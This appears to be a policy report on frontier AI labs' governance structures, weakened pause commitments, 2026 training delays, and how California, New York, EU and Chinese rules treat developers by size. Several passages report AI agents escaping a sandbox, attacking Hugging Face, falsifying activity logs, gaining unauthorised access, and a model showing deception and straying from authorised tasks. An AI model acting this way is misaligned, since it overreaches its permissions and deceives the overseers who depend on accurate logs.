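Seven people, most of them former OpenAI employees, founded Anthropic in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's plan as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company succeeds and others copy its practices. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Amodei says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

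Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its competitors but also speeds up the whole field. Because this plan makes growth part of Anthropic's safety strategy, the company could defend almost any new product or funding round as a way to gain influence. That makes it hard to tell when growth has begun to undermine safety.

Anthropic has sometimes given up a commercial advantage. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Amazon and Google later invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026.

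### What the protective structures can do

Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and running advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

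Being a public benefit corporation mainly protects directors who decide to give up profit. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the form lets a board pursue shareholders' interests and the public purpose at the same time. The form does much less to stop a board that prefers profit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on November 30, $2 million was about 18,800 shares. Even if shareholders sue, a court would normally accept any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in the matter, as long as a sensible person could have approved it.

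A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, a simple majority vote is enough unless the charter requires more. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it.

Anthropic decided that being a public benefit corporation wasn't enough because that legal form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. This gives the trustees great power over who runs Anthropic but little direct power over any particular model.

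That power was weaker in practice for part of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that four of the seven board seats were for directors chosen by the trust, but one of those seats had been vacant since May and was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs them.

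The trust kept its power to elect directors after the listing, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also concludes that it looks more like a good corporate governance body than an AI safety body. The appointments fit that description. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, former head of the US central bank, and the directors they have chosen include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. These people know how to supervise a large company, but they would need independent technical advice to challenge its researchers about a dangerous model.

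The OpenAI Foundation has more direct formal power. It appoints and removes the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding safety and security questions. But in October 2025, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation's wealth is also mostly OpenAI stock, so a decision that lowered the share price would leave it less money for charity.

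### How the pause commitments changed

The table compares early and later versions of each lab's commitment to stop.

| Developer | Early commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if models outpace the company's safety procedures | 2026: firm delay only in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| OpenAI | 2023: don't release a model whose risk is above "medium" after safeguards, or develop one above "high" | 2025: release a "High" capability model once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; may relax safeguards if another developer releases a similar model without them |
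| Google DeepMind | 2024: put release or development on hold, or take other precautions, if protections aren't ready | 2025: treat some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, since they work only if others adopt them |

OpenAI's change is partly in how it measures risk. In 2023 it rated a model's risk after safeguards, and in 2025 it began rating the model's abilities first and judging the safeguards separately. A model could get the same decision under both versions. The clause about other developers more clearly weakens the commitment, because the 2023 version had no such exception.

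Anthropic changed its commitment the most. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the protections needed at each capability level to keep risk acceptable. In version 3, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic presents the strictest protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

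Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before then. According to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six in October 2024. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. On May 14, 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main threat was large numbers of people getting around its filters. That may well be right, but changing the standard so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion.

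Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research. In April 2026 it gave the trust power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and said it might pause even when the policy didn't require it to.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for version 3. The earlier thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had done little about AI safety, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. On protection, Anthropic cited a report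 by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

These reasons don't all support dropping the promise. Ambiguous tests make it hard to know when a pause should begin, but Anthropic says it dealt with this by adding protections whenever it was unsure, and it could have kept doing so. If adequate security is impossible, the old policy would have required a pause.

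Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and this argument supports the change. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. But the company acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it changed the rule before the rule had required it to stop.

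Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The institute advised Anthropic to restore its earlier commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute and several reviewers favour strong action on AI risk. Readers can, however, check the change in wording without relying on the reviewers.

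In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic answers that it always described the policy as a living document, but critics reply that some employees had presented it to them as binding. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure. But the original promise was valuable because it was meant to hold even when stopping would hurt the company, and outsiders get much less reassurance from a promise that a company can withdraw as soon as it looks hard to keep.

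### Delays that cost something

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on new models within months of these criticisms. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. KIberblick's *Anthropic verschiebt nächstes Modelltraining* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it interrupted training and testing of its strongest models in September for safety work.

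In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it had shelved, so customers waited at most two months longer for a new model. OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent finishing the shelved model. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's test, so OpenAI may have used the time well, though nobody outside the company can compare the two models.

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and promised a longer delay if progress by January wasn't good enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rojas (2026), in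 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from improving models' capabilities to projects that include alignment.

KIberblick describes other measures. Anthropic plans to run its most sensitive models in isolated computing clusters and replace much of its outside software with its own. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though Amodei didn't say how serious they were. It also delayed some recent releases until it had improved its filters against misuse. Most of these measures are experiments or one-off steps that Anthropic hasn't promised to repeat.

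It is uncertain how far the delay will set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic were three months ahead, it could lose half its lead. But smaller research projects are continuing and should make up some of the lost time, according to KIberblick. METR also estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. At that speed, a year with six weeks of no progress would still bring as much improvement as about 21 months at the old rate.

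Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the short delay, though other news could have moved them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that the company's duty to the public might lead some investors to value it less. The rise suggests that a well-funded company can announce a short delay without an immediate financial penalty, but it is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay.

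Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an organisation that educates the public about AI, considers both periods too short to prevent a drastic acceleration. The wait also conflicts with Anthropic's commercial plans. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that the company must use AI to improve AI or lose to its rivals.

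In February, Anthropic published version 3 of its safety policy, which withdrew an earlier promise. In the same week, it refused a Pentagon demand to remove its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It kept those limits even though the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter addressed to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, denying that they had mishandled information.

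OpenAI says it dismissed three AI safety researchers after a "thorough investigation" found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

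*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also fear that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

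Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing work that made the public safer, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule without intending to punish dissent. The most useful evidence would be the messages, the wording of the policy, and how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons, but none of this is public. Whatever OpenAI's motive, researchers who aren't sure what counts as sensitive will probably tell outside evaluators less, and those evaluators are among the few people who can check a company's claims.

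### Growth, competition or new evidence?

The need for money best explains the changes in ownership and control. Google bought DeepMind almost nine years before ChatGPT was released, when there was no commercial race to build chatbots. When OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, it said it would have to invest billions of dollars, mostly in computing. SoftBank's condition in 2025 gave OpenAI a direct financial reason to restructure. Competition raised the amount each lab needed, but even a lab without rivals would have struggled to pay for frontier models with donations.

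Competition is the best explanation for Anthropic's weaker pause commitment, since it is the only reason the company gave that clearly supports the change. Growth may have contributed. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round twelve days before it published version 3 of the policy, and a company that had just raised so much would have found a long pause awkward. But investors had funded it under the old policy, and there is no public evidence that they asked for a change.

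Growth probably mattered in a less direct way. In 2023 Anthropic's models were far from the thresholds that would have required a pause, so the promise to pause barely constrained the company. By 2026 the models were close to some of those thresholds, and the company had far more customers and revenue to lose by pausing. The same could happen to any new lab that makes strict promises before it has a powerful model, so its early promises are weak evidence of what it will do later.

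New evidence explains the delays of late 2026 better than growth or competition, since both should have made the companies less willing to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He also argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. OpenAI had more direct evidence, since its own agents carried out the attack and its own tests found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra.

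The companies could also have had other motives. Both were asking for common rules in November, and a company that has already slowed down is more credible when it asks the government to slow its rivals. The dismissals at OpenAI are the hardest change to explain. A company with thousands of employees and plans to sell shares needs stricter rules on confidential information than a small research group does, so growth is a plausible cause. But outsiders don't know what the three researchers shared, so they can't tell whether OpenAI was applying an ordinary rule or protecting itself from criticism.

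## How do laws and public pledges treat developers of different sizes?

A developer can change its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but not the laws that apply to it. California and New York have passed laws that impose safety duties on frontier developers but require much less of those with low revenue. The European Union bases its rules on computing power and offers small firms help instead of exemptions. In China, most duties begin when a company of any size offers a service to the public.

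### California's two tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner.

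The table lists the main duties, using the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside testers' involvement |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
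| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A large developer must publish its framework and follow it, so breaking a promise in the framework can be illegal. But the company still decides what to promise. It could lawfully weaken a pause commitment by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days.

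The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid a serious incident would break the law without risking this fine, although its employees could still sue if it punished them for speaking up. The fine is also small for the richest companies, since Anthropic earns $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

Crossing the compute threshold is fairly cheap by industry standards. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, slightly less than Reflection AI pays for computing each month. The revenue test is much harder for a new lab to meet because investors' money doesn't count as revenue.

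### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version of the Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Large developers must publish similar frameworks and send similar summaries to a new state office.

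New York is stricter in a few ways. Every frontier developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement about their business every two years, and privately held ones must name anyone who owns 5% or more. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office can add reporting requirements without a new law.

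The original version of the RAISE Act had a size test that was better at covering new research labs. According to JD Supra, it defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. By the estimate above, a single run of 10²⁶ operations could be enough to pass that threshold. The original also covered smaller models that a developer trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the computing test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and no customers therefore moved from the strict category to the lenient one.

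Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the law adds a requirement for large frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Audits are probably among the most expensive duties in the three laws, so Illinois has widened the gap between what large and smaller developers must do.

### The European Union's compute test

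The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also put a model in this category because of its capabilities or reach, even if its training took fewer operations. The EU could therefore cover an efficient developer like DeepSeek, whose models fall below both compute thresholds by Epoch AI's estimates.

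Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights under an open licence removes some paperwork for ordinary models but doesn't remove these duties. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with no revenue could still be fined up to €15 million.

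The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these obligations. It lets small firms comply in simpler ways, and they can ask the Commission's AI Office for support, for example with outside evaluations. They must still assess a dangerous model.

The EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized firm could include some very rich labs. To qualify, a firm must have fewer than 250 staff and either revenue of no more than €50 million or assets of no more than €43 million. A lab with 50 employees, no sales and several billion dollars in the bank could therefore qualify, unless its links to a larger company rule it out.

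### What triggers China's rules

China's main rules date from August 2023 and cover generative AI services for the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing such a service, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

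These duties depend on who can use a service and what content it might produce, because the rules are mainly meant to control content and protect users. A modest chatbot needs approval if millions of people will use it, but a much more capable model doesn't if it stays inside a laboratory. The rules don't exempt small companies, so a start-up must prepare the same kinds of tests as Alibaba.

According to the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, in an interview summarised by ChinAI, China doesn't require regular attack tests of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on companies promptly reporting problems to the government. Some testing for other risks does take place. In July 2025, the government institute CAICT rated the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and put two in its high-risk category. CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models,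 so they are of little use for comparing a start-up with an incumbent.

### A new lab with computing power and almost no revenue

Suppose a lab in California has 80 employees, $3 billion from investors and $2 million in revenue in 2026. In March 2027 it starts a training run that will take 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A small company that trains a frontier model becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as training begins. It must protect employees who report dangers and tell the state about a critical incident within 15 days, but it doesn't need a safety framework or a dangerous-capability evaluation. If it offers the model to customers, it must publish a page of basic facts about the model's languages, purposes and restrictions. It doesn't have to publish this page if it keeps the model private and uses it for research.

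New York's law gives the lab a shorter deadline for reporting incidents if the model operates in the state. The EU's requirements are much heavier, because the model takes 20 times the computing at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The lab would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks before selling it in Europe, but could avoid most of this work by not offering it there. China's rules would apply only if the lab opened a service to the Chinese public.

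Now suppose the model succeeds and the lab's revenue passes $500 million by the end of November 2027. California still treats the lab as a smaller developer until January 2028, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. If the lab had reached that amount in January 2027, the delay would have been almost a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so a lab can become a major company before it legally counts as large.

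SB 53 counts the revenue of a controlling owner, so the result would change at once if a company like Google bought the lab. SpaceX's revenue counts toward xAI's total, for example, because SpaceX owns xAI. An investment from Nvidia would not change the result unless it gave Nvidia control.

### Who signed which pledge

Companies can promise to do more than the law requires, and most international pledges have no size threshold. The table shows which frontier developers signed each of four such pledges.

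| Pledge | Large or leading signatories | Smaller signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (May 2024, with later additions) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Cohere, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| EU Code of Practice (August 2025 list) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; xAI for the safety chapter only | Cohere, Mistral | Meta, all Chinese developers, the new research labs |
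| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None | Amazon, Microsoft, all smaller developers |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others | Mistral | Google, Meta |

The Seoul commitments have the broadest membership of the four. Twenty companies have signed, sixteen at first and four later, and they include Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese start-up 01.AI. All promised to publish a safety framework, but only the twelve on METR's December 2025 list had done so. The other eight included large companies such as Samsung and IBM as well as the smaller Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax, so a lack of money can't be the only reason.

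Signing the EU Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it is complying with the AI Act. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) explains that the Code covers copyright and transparency as well as safety. Many of the signatories are small European firms whose models are far from the frontier. The Code's rules on severe risks apply only to systemic-risk models, so fewer companies have accepted those rules than have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

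The White House accord is the only one of the four that no smaller developer signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Google could assign existing auditors and directors to this work, while a lab with 50 employees might have to recruit most of the people it needs. The accord is not legally binding, although President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to move ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

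Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. They acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies promised to build ways to shut their systems down, share warnings about serious incidents, and allow outside testing where appropriate. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the agreement is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). It sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so Mistral could sign without first publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul.

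Developers missing from these lists didn't necessarily refuse to sign. Safe Superintelligence didn't exist when companies signed the Seoul commitments, and small labs may not have been invited to the White House. But a lab can adopt any of these promises without attending a ceremony, and outsiders have more reason to ask why DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't join the Seoul commitments, since Z.ai did.

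### The dispute over exemptions

Supporters of exemptions argue that safety rules carry fixed costs, which are much easier for a large company to bear. OpenAI made this argument in an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

A year later, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies. He said smaller competitors would need extra staff, monitoring technology and review committees, all of which slow development. He added that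 the protections might also be necessary.

Critics also point to the timing of the big American labs' warnings about danger, which come just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models weaken the labs' commercial position (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has warned of persistent attacks by AI systems, many of them using Chinese open models, and said that people would need "really superior models" to fend them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI sells such models, so its warning is also a sales argument. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false. OpenAI's own agents had also just attacked Hugging Face, which was bad publicity for the company.

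The argument that regulation protects large developers from smaller competitors is much weaker against SB 53 as it stands. Smaller developers are exempt from its expensive duties, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai seem to fall below the compute threshold entirely. Brookings finds that much of the law requires what major companies already claim to do. The law therefore adds little cost for large or small developers. The argument would apply to a future law that required monitoring during training, or audits, for every developer above the compute threshold, particularly if the state offered small firms no help.

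Opponents of exemptions argue that danger depends on what a model can do, and that a cyberattack does its victim the same harm even if the model's developer has little revenue. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is about as capable as xAI's Grok 4 but took far less computing to train, so SB 53 would treat xAI as a large frontier developer and impose no duties on Moonshot. Newsom made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models.

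The legislature accepted part of this objection when it passed SB 53. In the law's opening findings, it supported sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may later pose a significant catastrophic risk and that lawmakers may then need to act.

Both sides have a point, but they are often talking about different duties. An annual outside audit could be a serious burden for a team of 60. Reporting a dangerous incident or naming the person who can stop a release is a very small one, and there seems to be little reason to exempt a lab with $2 billion from either. The original New York test would also have addressed much of the concern about cost, because a developer that can spend $100 million on computing can afford a few safety specialists.

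### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, a large developer, attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, an official in the California office that receives incident reports, told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and the law didn't cover those incidents either.

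All three companies have revenue far above $500 million, so the exemption for smaller developers made no difference. The problem was the unclear definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the exception for tests excluded the incident. That is debatable, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, and some of the agents falsified their activity logs.

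The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Investigators from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research then examined what the agents had done. OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

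After the law's first year, there is almost no evidence on whether the lighter rules for smaller developers work. KQED points out that other companies' silence doesn't prove their models have never escaped. A small lab has fewer people watching its systems and faces no civil penalty for failing to report, so an incident there could easily remain secret. Even among large companies, it was unclear whether anyone was complying, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August. No small developer is publicly known to have been driven out of the market by the law, but this is weak evidence about costs because the law requires so little of small developers.

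California has since begun setting up outside checks on developers. One new law creates state-approved auditors and another will register AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires a developer to hire one (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting.

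California can also reconsider which companies SB 53 covers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats this as one of the main choices in putting the law into practice. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. The recommendations must aim to make "large frontier developer" apply to "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is a poor measure of resources for a lab funded mainly by investors, so the department could recommend also counting funds raised or spending on computing.

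## Why might a larger or richer developer be safer, or less safe?

California and New York exempt smaller developers from their most expensive rules, partly because those rules cost a small company proportionally more. Large developers should therefore find it easier to take precautions. But they also have more products to launch and more shareholders to satisfy, which could make them less careful. Economists' models of AI races focus on how far ahead a developer is and how many rivals it has, neither of which is the same as size.

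### What money can buy

Much safety work costs about the same whatever the developer's size. If testing for dangerous capabilities and securing the weights cost $50 million a year, Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, would take in enough revenue to cover that in under seven hours. A new lab that had raised $2 billion from investors would have to spend 2.5% of that sum each year.

A rich developer can therefore afford to be careful, but it may not choose to be. The new lab can afford it too. The costs also aren't entirely fixed, because large developers usually have more models to test.

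A valuable company also has more to lose from an accident. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe if its losses are capped at what it can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A company worth $1 trillion that expected to pay in full would gain by spending up to $100 million to remove the risk. A lab worth $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, so it would gain by spending only up to $2 million.

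A richer developer may be more careful because it has more to lose if it is held liable for harm. This incentive weakens if courts can't trace the harm to one developer, and it fails for the worst disasters, which would cost more than any company is worth. A valuable company also loses more by delaying. If a month's delay cost 5% of sales, Anthropic would lose about $280 million, while a lab with no sales would lose nothing.

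Reputation gives established companies another reason to be careful. Williams and colleagues note that a developer known for safety may find it easier to attract customers, partners and staff, and may suffer less damage after an incident. A lab with no customers benefits less from such a reputation, although it still has to recruit.

### Why a smaller developer might take more care

A lab with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence, has no customers pressing it for a release, though its investors may. Founders of a small lab can choose its mission and see for themselves whether staff follow it. Research on workplace deaths offers a partial parallel. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) used American data from 1992 to 2001 and separated the size of a worksite from the size of the firm that owned it. The smallest sites were the most dangerous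 in every size of firm, according to RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?*. Insurance Journal's *Small is safer* (2006) reports that among manufacturers with at least 1,000 workers, sites with fewer than 20 people had eight times the death rate of sites with 1,000 or more.

Small businesses with a single site did better than the researchers had expected. The riskiest places were small sites owned by firms with several sites. Mendeloff suggested that an owner who works on site might feel more responsible for injuries than a hired manager would. This explanation is plausible, but it hasn't been measured. It also applies only partly to AI, because a factory owner knows the workers who might get hurt, while the founder of a lab will never meet most of the people a model could harm.

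The simplest reason a small developer might be safer is that a weaker model can do less damage. This doesn't show that the developer is careful, and it stops applying once the developer's models catch up, as Moonshot's nearly have.

### Do followers cut corners?

A developer that is behind has a reason to skip tests, since it has to move faster than the leader to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with pairs of volunteers. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

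The researchers had planned to test whether players took fewer risks when the maximum was 90% rather than 60%, and found no difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was that a lead slightly increased the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

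The opponent's behaviour was a more reliable predictor. If one player chose Unsafe, the other's odds of doing so in the next round rose by roughly 80%. Carelessness could therefore spread in either direction between leader and follower. However, a player's risky choices endangered only that player's own winnings, an important difference from AI development, where risky choices can also endanger others.

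The main reply is that companies that follow the leader can copy its safety methods cheaply. Askell and colleagues observe that late entrants can use the leader's research for free and know more about what customers and regulators want. For example, Thinking Machines borrowed one of OpenAI's methods to test Inkling.

A lab that copies another's safety methods saves money but much less time, because it still has to run them on every new model. If proper testing takes six weeks, a lab that is three months behind can close almost half the gap by skipping it. The temptation to skimp on testing therefore remains even when the safety research is free.

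### The "Racing to the precipice" model

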